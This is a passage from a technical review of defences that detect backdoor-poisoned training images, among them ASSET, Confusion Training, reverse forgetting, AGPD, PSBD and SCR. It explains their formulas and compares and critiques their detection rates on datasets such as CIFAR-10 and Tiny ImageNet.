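ASSET addresses this by nesting one pass of the procedure inside another. The inner pass picks out the samples most likely to be poisoned, and the outer pass raises the loss only on these. If half of them are poisoned, $\rho$ in the formula rises from 0.01 to 0.5. ASSET also sets its own loss thresholds, so the defender doesn't have to estimate how much of the data is poisoned.

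Unlike Confusion Training, ASSET doesn't need labels on the suspect data. It therefore also works for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns representations from unlabelled images and a developer then trains a classifier on top. When Pan and colleagues adapted older detectors to this setting, none found more than 26% of the poison on average. ASSET did much better, and they report that it detected poison reliably in all 56 settings they tested, including the Narcissus attack.

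### The comparison with Telltale

In 2025, Gao and colleagues tested both methods against Telltale on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the TPR followed by the FPR.

| Data | ASSET | Confusion Training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% poison | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 95.5% / 0.6% |
| Source-specific, 2% poison and 4% cover | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
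| Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% poison and 0.3% cover | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 2.0% |
| No poison | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |

Confusion Training caught only 3 of the 25 Narcissus images while flagging about 4,150 clean ones, which is hardly better than picking images at random. This confirms what Pan and colleagues reported two years earlier. On the other two attacks, Confusion Training's true positive rate was close to what Qi and colleagues found for similar attacks.

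The results are worse for ASSET, which flagged about 18,500 of the 50,000 images in an unpoisoned dataset. Gao and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the data is poisoned, and the formula above supports this explanation. With $\rho = 0$ the two pushes cancel, so only accidental differences between the samples remain, and a threshold will still split them into two groups. Under the source-specific attack, ASSET removed over a third of the clean data and left more than a quarter of the poison. It flagged clean images about as often as it did in the unpoisoned dataset, and poisoned images only about twice as often as clean ones.

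Qi and colleagues, who designed Confusion Training, report an FPR of 2.2% on clean CIFAR-10 and 3.3% on clean GTSRB. Gao and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the method's designers didn't explicitly test it on clean data. Their own measured rate on CIFAR-10 is three times as high. The size of the reference set might explain the difference, but they don't state what size they used.

A comparison run by the designers of one of the competing methods also deserves some caution, especially when the other methods are sensitive to their settings. Confusion Training's TPRs and ASSET's success against Narcissus agree with earlier results, so the caution applies mainly to ASSET's poor results in the other three tests.

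### Reverse forgetting

Yan and You (2026), in *Backdoor poisoned sample detection via reverse forgetting*, pursue the same goal as Confusion Training without using any false labels. ABL makes a network forget the backdoor, whereas their method makes it forget the clean majority and keep the backdoor. They measure forgetting by the entropy of the network's prediction,

$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p(y_i\mid x)\,\ln p(y_i\mid x),$$

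where $C$ is the number of classes. Entropy is low when the network is sure of its answer and high when it spreads its bets. With ten classes it is about 0.08 if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if all classes get 10%.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, then briefly trains it to give high-entropy predictions on a clean reference set 2% to 5% the size of the dataset (1,000 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10). This set is too small to make the network forget clean images in general, so the defender adds the 10% to 20% of suspect images whose predictions now have the highest entropy, assuming they are clean too.

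The main stage lasts 50 epochs. With $D'$ for the enlarged clean set and $D_o$ for the remaining suspect images, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_o}[\ell] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}[H],$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$. Most of the images in $D_o$ are clean as well, and the network continues to learn their correct labels. This may seem to defeat the purpose, but the entropy term is stronger. If the network can't distinguish a clean airplane in $D_o$ from one in $D'$, the best compromise is to give "airplane" a probability of about 27% and spread the rest evenly. Its entropy is then about 2.2, while that of a poisoned image can stay near zero. Finally, the defender splits all the entropy values into two groups with two-means clustering and flags the images below a threshold between the two centres.

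On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, Yan and You report an average TPR of 99.28% and an average FPR of 0.06% over four attacks: BadNets, a blended attack, SIG and WaNet. All the false positives occurred with WaNet, which also had the lowest TPR, at 97.3%. At a 1% poisoning rate, the TPR for the other three attacks was at least 98.5%, with no false positives. On Tiny ImageNet, the average TPR was 98.8%. Yan and You give an average FPR of 0.58% for that dataset, but their figures for the individual attacks average 0.33%.

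Detection accuracy depends on the balance between the two terms. With $\beta = 1$, the FPR for WaNet rose from 0.24% to 1.83% because the network didn't forget enough. With $\beta = 5$, the FPR fell to zero, but the TPR fell to 95.4% because the network had begun to forget the backdoor too.

These are the best detection rates of the three methods, but Yan and You compared their method with three other defences, not with Confusion Training or ASSET. They also didn't test Narcissus, whose trigger is so closely tied to ordinary features that forgetting those features might remove the backdoor here as well. They report no results on clean data, where two-means clustering would still produce two groups. The FPR of 0.06% therefore doesn't show that the method avoids the false alarms Gao and colleagues found with ASSET.

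### What the extra training costs

On a single graphics card, Confusion Training took 150 minutes to examine CIFAR-10 and 93 minutes to examine GTSRB. Spectral Signatures, which trains only one network, took 77 and 41 minutes. Confusion Training has six rounds, but the datasets shrink, so the ordinary training in step 1 is equivalent to only 1.77 full runs. Yan and You report 0.75 hours for reverse forgetting on CIFAR-10, and between 0.64 and 2.31 hours for the defences they compared it with. These times aren't directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, who may have used different hardware.

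The network that examines the data can be much smaller than the final model, which reduces the compute it needs relative to training that model. Qi and colleagues purified ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and trained a much larger vision transformer on the cleaned data. The transformer reached about 81% accuracy, compared with about 67% for a ResNet-18, and had an ASR of 0% under all three attacks.

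## AGPD and PSBD: gradients and dropout in a trained network

Confusion Training, ASSET and reverse forgetting all need extra training. AGPD and PSBD take less computation because they train one network on the suspect data in the usual way, then measure how its predictions depend on its activations. AGPD does this with gradients, and PSBD does it by switching activations off at random. Both need some clean images. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, AGPD used ten per class, and PSBD used 2,500 without labels.

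### Gradients with respect to activations

AGPD, the detector that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, propose, uses a different gradient from the one in training. It measures how the score of an image's label would change if the activations at some layer changed. A convolutional layer produces a set of channels, each of which is a small grid of activations that records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Averaging the gradient over the $H \times W$ positions of the grid gives one number per channel:

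$$g_c(x,y) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\frac{\partial s_y(x)}{\partial a_c(i,j)},$$

where $s_y$ is the score of label $y$ before the softmax and $a_c(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$. If $g_c$ is large and positive, a stronger response in that channel would raise the score. The direction of the whole vector $g$ therefore reflects which patterns the prediction is sensitive to.

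This gradient would be useless if taken just before the last layer, where Spectral Signatures and similar detectors often take their features. The last layer is linear, so the gradient of the airplane score there is the same list of weights for every image. In earlier layers the gradient varies, because many later units output zero and pass no gradient back, and which units do so depends on the image. Two images can therefore get the same label but have gradients that point in different directions. Yuan and colleagues expect this of a clean airplane and a poisoned frog, since the network must map two very different images to one prediction.

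To examine a class, the defender picks one clean image from it as a reference and measures the angle between the reference's gradient and that of every suspect image with the same label. Yuan and colleagues place each image at its angle on a circle and call the result the gradient circular distribution. Images in the target class should cover a longer arc than those in a clean class, with the clean images near the reference and the poisoned ones in a separate group.

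### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for wings and one for the trigger, and the airplane score is the larger of the two activations. A clean airplane has activations (3, 0) and a poisoned frog has (0, 3), so both score 3. Slightly increasing the wing activation would raise the clean airplane's score, but slightly increasing the trigger activation would not, so its gradient is (1, 0), an arrow pointing right. The frog's gradient is (0, 1), an arrow pointing up. In the running example, the class labelled "airplane" has 5,000 arrows pointing right and 500 pointing up, while in a clean class all the arrows point the same way.

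Yuan and colleagues measure the dispersion of a class with two reference directions. One is the gradient of the clean image, and the other is the gradient that lies furthest from it. With $\theta_0(x_i)$ and $\theta_*(x_i)$ for the angles between sample $x_i$ and these two directions, the dispersion is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\cos\theta_0(x_i) - \cos\theta_*(x_i)\big)^2}.$$

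In the example, the furthest gradient belongs to a poisoned frog. The two cosines are 1 and 0 for every clean airplane and 0 and 1 for every poisoned frog, so $\rho = 1$. In the clean class, all the cosines are 1 and $\rho = 0$.

With 50 poisoned frogs instead of 500, $\rho$ would still be 1, whereas the variance that Spectral Signatures relies on shrinks as the share of poisoned images falls. But one odd image in a clean class could have the same effect on $\rho$.

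### Picking the class, then the samples

AGPD first looks for the target class:

1. Compute $\rho$ for every class at every convolutional layer.
2. At each layer, subtract the median $\rho$ of all classes from each class's $\rho$. Divide the result by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a class from that median.
3. Choose the layer with the highest resulting score, and treat every class that scores above $e^2 \approx 7.4$ at that layer as a target class.

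For example, if the median dispersion is 0.10 and the median deviation is 0.02, a class with a dispersion of 0.50 scores $0.40/(1.4826 \times 0.02) \approx 13.5$. This comparison fails if every class is a target, as in all-to-all attacks, where the trigger shifts each image to the next class. So if no class stands out, AGPD treats any class with a dispersion above 0.3 as a target. Yuan and colleagues justify this cut-off with the same kind of attack they test it on.

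Within a target class, each image gets a closeness score:

$$s(x_i) = \frac{1-\cos\theta_*(x_i)}{\big(1-\cos\theta_*(x_i)\big) + \big(1-\cos\theta_0(x_i)\big)}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, the score is 1 for the clean airplanes and 0 for the poisoned frogs. AGPD removes the images that score below 0.05, finds the furthest gradient among the remaining images, and repeats this until the class is empty. It then finds a stretch of rounds in which the distribution of scores barely changed, and flags only the images it removed before the middle of that stretch. The idea is that the early rounds remove poison, the distribution changes little once the poison is gone, and it changes again when the method starts removing many clean images.

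### How well AGPD detects poison

Yuan and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, with a poisoning rate of 10%, or 5% for clean-label attacks. The table shows most of the results and includes Tang and colleagues' detector, SCAn, for comparison. Each cell gives the TPR followed by the FPR.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, SCAn | CIFAR-10, AGPD | Tiny ImageNet, AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|
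| BadNets | 96.0% / 0% | 90.1% / 0.03% | 99.9% / 0.16% |
| Blend | 99.6% / 0% | 100% / 0.02% | 100% / 0.05% |
| ISSBA | 97.3% / 0.01% | 99.6% / 0.04% | 99.9% / 0.04% |
| WaNet | 87.4% / 0.07% | 97.8% / 0.31% | 99.8% / 0.12% |
| IAB | 99.2% / 0.47% | 88.3% / 1.13% | 99.9% / 0.04% |
| TaCT | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% | 100% / 0.43% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.2% / 1.15% | 89.3% / 0.33% | 100% / 0.17% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 99.5% / 0% | 100% / 0.04% | – |
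| CTRL (clean-label) | 0% / 5.0% | 99.8% / 0.01% | – |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0% / 0% | 97.3% / 0.02% | – |

Across all attacks, AGPD averaged a TPR of 96.7% and an FPR of 0.17% on CIFAR-10, and 99.9% and 0.14% on Tiny ImageNet. SCAn's average TPR was 72.8% on CIFAR-10 and 79.1% on Tiny ImageNet. AGPD's lead on CIFAR-10 comes entirely from CTRL and two all-to-all attacks, where SCAn detected none of the poisoned samples. On the other nine attacks, SCAn's average TPR was slightly higher than AGPD's, at 97.1% against 96.1%.

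The low FPRs also need careful interpretation, because AGPD flags images only in the classes it identifies as targets. Tiny ImageNet had 450 training images per class in these tests, out of 90,000. If AGPD picked only the target class, its FPR could not exceed about 0.56%, even if it flagged every clean image in that class. An FPR of 0.14% would then correspond to about a quarter of that class's clean images, and the 0.43% under TaCT to more than three quarters. A classifier trained on the remaining images might do badly on that class with little effect on its overall accuracy.

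On the smaller texture dataset DTD, the average TPR was 99.6% and the average FPR was 1.4%. On GTSRB, whose classes vary in size, the average TPR was 93.8% and the average FPR was 0.2%. The TPR was again lowest under IAB, at 79.6%. Networks retrained on the purified CIFAR-10 data had an ASR of 9.7% under IAB and below 5% under the eight other attacks that Yuan and colleagues checked.

AGPD also found 92% of the poison when the data contained five different triggers, each with its own target class. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, its TPR was around 90% under most attacks, while SCAn and activation clustering found almost none of the poison. This fits the two-dimensional example, where the dispersion doesn't depend on the amount of poison. Even one clean image per class was enough for a TPR above 90% under many attacks.

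Confusion Training did about as well in a comparison on four attacks, with TPRs between 92% and 100%, but it used 2,000 clean images. AGPD took five minutes on CIFAR-10, not counting the time to train the network.

In one of two further tests of AGPD's reliance on the single furthest gradient, Yuan and colleagues gave the target label to up to 1,000 ordinary images from other classes. AGPD still found at least 99.8% of the poisoned images, but with 1,000 mislabelled images its FPR rose to 1.8%, partly because it flagged those images too. They added mislabelled images only to the target class, so it is unclear whether a few in a clean class could make that class look like the target.

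The other test used weaker clean-label versions of the Blend attack. The standard method missed all the poisoned images even when the ASR was 88%, because the target class no longer stood out. Averaging over the 200 furthest gradients instead of using one raised the TPR to almost 100%. This also worked for a version with an ASR of 51%, but the FPR was 11%. Since the target class holds only a tenth of the data, an FPR that high means AGPD must also have flagged images in at least one clean class.

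### Do gradients separate poison better than activations?

Yuan and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoored network maps clean and poisoned samples of the target class to similar activations, but from different directions. To check whether gradients separate the two groups better than activations do, they computed silhouette scores for both under eight attacks, taking the highest score over all convolutional layers. Gradients scored higher for all eight attacks. The difference was large for Blend (0.70 against 0.49) and tiny for IAB (0.47 against 0.46), the attack on which AGPD did worst.

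This supports the choice of gradients but not the whole explanation. The activations had silhouette scores between 0.38 and 0.54, so they were fairly well separated in at least one layer, and SCAn's results confirm that this was often enough to detect the poison. The CTRL attack is better evidence for the explanation because its poisoned and clean activations lie close together in two-dimensional plots. SCAn, Beatrix and activation clustering found none of its poisoned samples, while AGPD found nearly all of them.

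### PSBD: predictions that don't move

Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off when the network makes predictions. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead train a network on the suspect data without dropout, then turn dropout on and see whether the predictions change.

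The PSBD paper first measured how much the network's confidence varied over repeated predictions with dropout. If a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary features, the confidence should vary less on poisoned images than on clean ones. It varied less under BadNets, but under WaNet it sometimes varied as much as on clean images, and under Adaptive-Blend slightly more.

A change of predicted class, which PSBD calls a prediction shift, worked better. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets or WaNet, one dropout rate changed about 80% of the predictions on clean images but almost none of those on poisoned images. Nearly all the changed predictions on clean images were for the target class. In a network without a backdoor, about 60% of the changed predictions on clean images were also for a single class.

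PSBD measures the loss of confidence rather than just the change of label. With $c$ for the class the network predicts without dropout, the score of an image is

$$\mathrm{PSU}(x) = P_c(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_c^{(i)}(x),$$

where $P_c^{(i)}$ is the probability of the same class in the $i$-th prediction with dropout. Li, Chen and colleagues used $k = 3$ in their study of the shifts. Suppose a network gives a clean frog a 98% probability of being a frog, but only 10%, 5% and 15% with dropout. Its score is 0.88. If a poisoned frog gets 99% for "airplane" without dropout and 97%, 99% and 95% with it, its score is 0.02. *Low* scores are therefore suspicious.

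The defender can't see which images are poisoned, so PSBD chooses the dropout rate by comparing the suspect data with the clean reference set. It seeks a rate that changes about 80% of the predictions on the reference set and makes the gap between the two sets' shares of changed predictions as large as possible. If no poisoned image's prediction changes, 10% poison lowers the suspect data's share from 80% to 72%. With 1% poison, the share falls only to 79.2%, so small differences between the clean images in the two sets could affect the choice.

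PSBD also uses the reference set to set its threshold, flagging every suspect image that scores below the 25th percentile of the clean reference images' scores. If clean training images had the same distribution of scores, PSBD would flag a quarter of them whether or not the dataset was poisoned. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as how much clean data the defender is willing to lose.

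### How well PSBD detects poison

They tested seven attacks with a ResNet-18. The stated poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 2% on Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives the TPR followed by the FPR.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 10.4% | 98.7% / 20.2% | 98.9% / 8.8% |
| Blend | 100% / 13.5% | 91.0% / 20.7% | 91.9% / 10.8% |
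| Trojan | 98.3% / 17.1% | 95.2% / 21.2% | 96.1% / 22.2% |
| Label-consistent | 99.2% / 13.0% | 94.4% / 20.3% | 83.9% / 3.9% |
| WaNet | 100% / 11.6% | 99.6% / 11.5% | 95.9% / 8.6% |
| ISSBA | 100% / 11.3% | 99.9% / 21.1% | 88.6% / 20.9% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 98.2% / 18.4% | 89.9% / 19.4% | 94.9% / 9.5% |
| Average | 99.4% / 13.6% | 95.5% / 19.2% | 92.9% / 12.1% |

PSBD's TPR is high throughout, but it also flags many clean images. Under Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, it found about 491 of 500 poisoned images and flagged about 9,100 clean ones, a precision of 5%. SCAn had an average FPR of only 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and found at least 89% of the poisoned images under six of the attacks, but none under Adaptive-Blend. Li, Chen and colleagues don't report an ASR after retraining, so it's unclear whether the backdoor would survive on GTSRB, where a TPR of 91% against Blend leaves about 350 poisoned images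 in the data.

Yang and colleagues later used both AGPD and PSBD as baselines for SCR, which they report had a higher average TPR than either.

### Is "neuron bias" the reason?

Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the shifts to what they call neuron bias. They suggest that during training, some paths through the network become biased toward the features of particular classes, and a backdoor creates an especially strong path to the target class. Dropout removes many of the features that identify a clean frog, so this bias leads the network to predict "airplane". The prediction for a poisoned frog already depends on the strong path, so it stays the same.

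For direct evidence, they compared an image with its triggered version in a BadNets network. The 512 feature maps of the last convolutional layer looked very different without dropout and almost identical with it. They found a similar pattern under WaNet. But if the network predicts "airplane" for both versions, we would expect their features to be similar so close to the output, whatever the cause. The test for similarity was also loose. Two activations matched if both were non-zero and differed by at most 1, yet the colour scale in the plots runs only from 0 to 1. Unless they rescaled the values for display, any two non-zero activations would have matched.

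Independent support for part of the explanation comes from Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, who add random noise to the activations instead of setting them to zero. They show that the score of class $k$ is then the sum of a part that grows with the noise level $\sigma$ and a part $e_k(x)$ that depends on the image but stays bounded. Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the prediction is

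$$\arg\max_k \left( (Uv)_k + \frac{e_k(x)}{\sigma} \right),$$

where $U$ holds the weights of the last layer and $v$ depends on the network and the noise, but not on the image. With enough noise, the second term vanishes and the image no longer matters. Ren and colleagues found that the predictions of backdoored networks then concentrated on the target class, while those of clean networks were more spread out. So the bias towards the target class appears under another kind of disturbance too, although this doesn't show that particular paths cause it.

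Such a bias would also affect clean airplanes. If dropout pushes every image towards "airplane", their predictions should stay the same, so their scores should be low as well. Clean airplanes may make up many of PSBD's false positives, but Li, Chen and colleagues don't break these down by class.

The PSBD paper's supplementary results on Tiny ImageNet suggest that the bias towards the target class isn't essential. Under dropout, predictions for clean images shifted mainly to a few other classes, and only some shifted to the target class. Predictions for poisoned images still mostly stayed the same, and PSBD could still detect them. In that case, the predictions must survive dropout because the network recognises the trigger more robustly than ordinary features, and not just because dropout shifts every image towards the target class.

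### Where PSBD struggles

The shifts were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, and under ISSBA the drift towards the target class was weaker even on CIFAR-10. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the lower TPR for ISSBA on Tiny ImageNet to the network not having learned ordinary features well, since its clean accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 61.5% for a network trained on clean data. The Trojan network's accuracy was almost as low, at 47.0%, yet PSBD found 96% of its poisoned images. Both networks had FPRs above 20%, though, so a network's low accuracy may do more to make PSBD flag clean images than to make it miss poisoned ones.

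Halving the poisoning rate to 5% lowered the TPR for Blend from 100% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.0% to 85.9% on GTSRB. The TPR for the label-consistent attack on GTSRB also fell, from 94.4% to 84.4%. Li, Chen and colleagues suspect that less poison creates a weaker bias that random fluctuations disturb more easily. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the TPR for the label-consistent attack rose from 83.9% to 98.3%.

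The PSBD paper also tests an attacker who, beyond poisoning data, controls the training and optimises the network against PSBD's score. PSBD still found at least 96.7% of the poisoned samples under BadNets and WaNet, and wrongly flagged at most 15.7% of the clean ones. The paper does not test vision transformers or larger datasets, and it acknowledges that the method rests mainly on observation, with little theory behind it.

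## SCR: deviations from a small set of verified clean samples

Clean images with the same label can differ a great deal. An airplane photographed from an unusual angle may lie further from the class average than a poisoned frog, which is why Spectral Signatures removed the wrong images in the earlier example. Tang and colleagues noticed a similar problem in a face-recognition dataset, where clean classes containing both baby and adult photographs looked more contaminated than other clean classes, although still far less so than attacked ones.

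SCR (semantic counterfactual residualization), which Yang and colleagues published as a preprint in November 2026, removes as much of this ordinary variation as it can before looking for poison. For each suspect image, it builds a clean substitute, the "counterfactual", from verified images with the same label, then examines only the difference between the two. SCAn has a similar aim but assumes that pose, lighting and so on vary in the same way in every class. SCR doesn't need this assumption to build the substitute, because the verified images it uses come from the suspect image's own class.

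### How SCR works

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records each image's activations in a late convolutional layer. Let $z_i$ be these activations for suspect image $i$, and let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be the activations for the $K$ verified images with the same label. SCR rebuilds $z_i$ as a weighted average of the references,

$$\hat z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,c_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} = 1,$$

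with the weights that bring $\hat z_i$ as close as possible to $z_i$. The weights differ from image to image, so a side view of an airplane can draw mainly on verified side views. The residual is what remains:

$$r_i = z_i - \hat z_i.$$

A large residual doesn't prove that an image is poisoned, because 30 references can't reproduce every detail of a clean one. But in a clean class these leftovers should differ from image to image, whereas a trigger should shift the poisoned images in roughly the same direction. SCR therefore fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the residuals in each class. In simplified form, the mixture is

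$$r \sim (1-\pi)\,\mathcal N(m,\Sigma_0) + \pi\,\mathcal N(m+\delta,\Sigma_1),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of shifted samples and $\delta$ is the shift they have in common.

Fitting two groups to a clean class usually produces some value of $\delta$ too, just as two-means clustering always returns two groups. SCR therefore screens the classes first, comparing the strength of the shift in each class with the median over all classes. It examines individual images only in classes that stand out. SCAn screens classes in a similar way, with the same cut-off that AGPD later used.

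Within a suspicious class, SCR scores each image by how far its residual extends along the shared shift. In its simplest form, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\langle r_i, \delta\rangle}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

SCR uses the scores of verified clean images to set a threshold and flags any image that scores above it. Comparing against verified images also shows which of the two groups is poisoned, which activation clustering has to determine by other means. Group size isn't always a reliable guide. In one BadNets test on CIFAR-100 with a 5% poisoning rate, the target class had 2,500 poisoned images and only about 500 clean ones.

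### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each image's activations are two numbers. The first reflects the camera angle, and the second reflects something the trigger changes. The defender has two verified airplane images, a front view at (0, 0) and a side view at (10, 0). Their weighted averages are the points on the line between them. The table shows how SCR would treat five images labelled "airplane".

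| Image | Activations | Substitute | Residual | Length of residual | Score along the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, nearly from the side | (9, 0.2) | (9, 0) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clean, extreme angle | (13, 0.1) | (10, 0) | (3, 0.1) | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Poisoned | (3, 1.9) | (3, 0) | (0, 1.9) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Poisoned | (4, 2.0) | (4, 0) | (0, 2.0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Poisoned | (7, 2.1) | (7, 0) | (0, 2.1) | 2.1 | 2.1 |

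The average of the two references is (5, 0). The first clean image is 4.0 away from it, while the poisoned images are only 2.2 to 2.9 away, so a detector that measured distance from the class average would wrongly flag the clean image. After SCR subtracts the substitute, only 0.2 of the clean image's distance remains.

The second clean image lies outside the range of the references, so its residual is longer than those of the poisoned images. But the image scores only 0.1, because its residual points sideways while the shared shift $\delta = (0, 2)$ points straight up. If verified airplanes score at most 0.3 in this direction, a threshold of 0.3 flags all three poisoned images and neither clean one.

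Real activations are less tidy than this. To illustrate the method, Yang and colleagues plotted BAAT on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the target class poisoned. The clean and poisoned images overlapped in the original activations and separated more clearly, but not perfectly, in the residuals. Only the attacked class passed the screening.

### Detection rates

With 30 references per class, SCR had an average TPR of 99.71% and an average FPR of 1.96% over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. Over nine attacks, its average TPR and FPR were 99.87% and 0.43% on CIFAR-100, and 99.81% and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet. The lowest TPR in any single test was 98.2%. Each figure is a mean over ten runs. Yang and colleagues also report that SCR had a higher average TPR than any of the eight other detectors they tested, and that the average ASR was below 1% after retraining on the purified data.

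SCR had its lowest TPR on CIFAR-10 poisoned with BadNets, a simple attack that many detectors catch. With 1% of the images poisoned, it found 491 of the 500 poisoned images and flagged about 505 clean ones, a precision of 49%. Precision was lower against TaCT, the source-specific attack, where SCR found 998 of 1,000 poisoned images but also flagged about 2,900 clean ones.

As with AGPD, SCR can have a low overall FPR and still discard many of the target class's clean images. If SCR flagged images only in the target class, it discarded about 43% of that class's clean images on CIFAR-100, nearly half on Tiny ImageNet and about a fifth on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models retrained on the purified data lose some accuracy on particular classes.

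The screening also does not always isolate the target class. Under TaCT on Tiny ImageNet, the FPR was 0.56%, but a single class has only 0.5% of the images, so SCR must have flagged clean images in at least one other class.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tested a network's features and found that about 60% were not normally distributed. It concludes that detectors that assume Gaussian features, such as SCAn and SPECTRE, are unreliable against triggers that vary from image to image. SCR fits its Gaussian mixture to residuals instead of features, and it found at least 99.9% of the poison under SSBA, an attack with such triggers. If the residuals aren't Gaussian either, this evidently did little harm in that test.

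### What each step contributes

Yang and colleagues replaced or removed one step at a time and repeated the tests. Each cell gives the average TPR followed by the average FPR.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
| Substitute: average of all references | 90.51% / 0.58% | 77.48% / 0.01% | 44.44% / 0.04% |
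| Substitute: average of the five nearest references | 80.08% / 0.37% | 88.36% / 0.01% | 65.56% / 0.04% |
| Substitute: nearest reference | 18.13% / 0.16% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| No class screening | 99.81% / 47.07% | 99.87% / 56.22% | 99.81% / 63.03% |
| Score: length of the residual | 70.23% / 0.72% | 15.97% / 0.02% | 25.48% / 0.03% |

Using only the nearest reference fails almost completely. The two-dimensional example suggests why. The poisoned image at (3, 1.9) is nearest to the front view, which gives a residual of (3, 1.9), and the one at (7, 2.1) is nearest to the side view, which gives (−3, 2.1). The residuals again include the camera angle, which shifts them in opposite directions. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this version flagged practically nothing, poisoned or clean, so the attacked classes probably didn't pass the screening.

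Averaging several references works better, but neither way of averaging is best on all three datasets. The average of all references gave a TPR of 44.44% on Tiny ImageNet, which is four ninths to two decimal places. Nine attacks would produce this mean TPR if the method found all the poison under four of them and none under the other five. That pattern would also suggest that the screening caused the misses, because missing the target class means missing all its poison.

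Scoring images by the length of the residual reduced the TPR to between 16% and 70%. A residual has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and its small components in all of them add up. If a clean residual has 512 independent components, each with a standard deviation of 1, its squared length is about 512, give or take 32. A shift of length 5 moves a poisoned image five standard deviations in the direction of the shift. But it adds only 25 to the squared length on average, less than one standard deviation, so length barely distinguishes the poisoned image from a clean one.

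Class screening barely changes the TPR, but without it SCR flags about half of all clean images. The cause is similar to overfitting. SCR chooses the direction of the shift to fit the suspect images, so even in a clean class it may fit an accidental pattern in their residuals. SCR does not use the references to choose this direction, so they tend to score lower along it, and a threshold based on them is too low for the suspect images. Yang and colleagues solve this by not applying the threshold to classes that look clean, but the effect may remain in the target class, which would help explain why so many of its clean images are also flagged.

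The screening also gives SCR an advantage on clean data. SCR found no suspicious class and flagged no images in the unpoisoned versions of all three datasets, whereas Confusion Training and Telltale both flagged images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10. A positive result from SCR is therefore better evidence of an attack than one from those methods, though tests on three well-curated datasets don't establish how often SCR would raise false alarms on messier data.

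### How many references SCR needs

Yang and colleagues varied the number of references per class from 3 to 50. Very small sets made detection worse because they cover too little of the variation within a class and give an unreliable threshold. The TPR stopped improving much at around 30 references, while larger sets continued to lower the FPR.

A subtype missing from the references can look like a backdoor. Suppose 2% of the airplanes in a dataset are seaplanes. The chance that 30 randomly chosen airplanes include no seaplane is $0.98^{30} \approx 55\%$, and with 50 it is still 36%. Without a seaplane among the references, all the seaplanes may have similar residuals, because none of the substitutes has floats. Whether the class then fails the screening depends on how strong this shift is compared with the shifts in other classes.

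The number of images to verify also grows with the number of classes. At 30 images per class, CIFAR-100 needs 3,000 verified images and Tiny ImageNet needs 6,000. The full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, would need 30,000. SCAn needs fewer because it estimates the variation from all classes together. Tang and colleagues could identify the target class with a clean set 0.3% the size of the dataset.

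### When a reference is poisoned

The references must also be clean, because even one poisoned sample among them could weaken detection. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a triggered airplane at (5, 2) gets into the reference set. SCR can then use it to rebuild other poisoned images. The residual of the image at (4, 2) shrinks from 2.0 to about 0.4, and the residuals of the three poisoned images no longer point in the same direction.

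Contaminated clean sets can also seriously weaken other defences. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) deliberately contaminated the clean sets of five defences. One of them, a detector that looks for triggers in the frequencies of an image, found 99.95% of the poisoned samples with 100 clean references, but only 3.11% after one reference was replaced with a poisoned image. I-BAU, which repairs backdoored models, normally lowered the ASR to 12.6%, but left it at 81.8% when eight of its 1,000 references were poisoned.

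SCAn is less fragile. Tang and colleagues report that it still worked when up to 17% of its clean images in each class were contaminated. It uses those images only to estimate how the clean data varies overall, so a few bad ones have little effect. SCR rebuilds individual images from its references and may be less tolerant of bad ones, but the two-dimensional example doesn't show how much less.

Inspecting images by hand isn't a reliable safeguard. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at picking clean samples when the attack changed the labels, though they still missed many poisoned ones. When the attack changed only the images, people did about as well as random selection. Several automated methods did worse than random selection.

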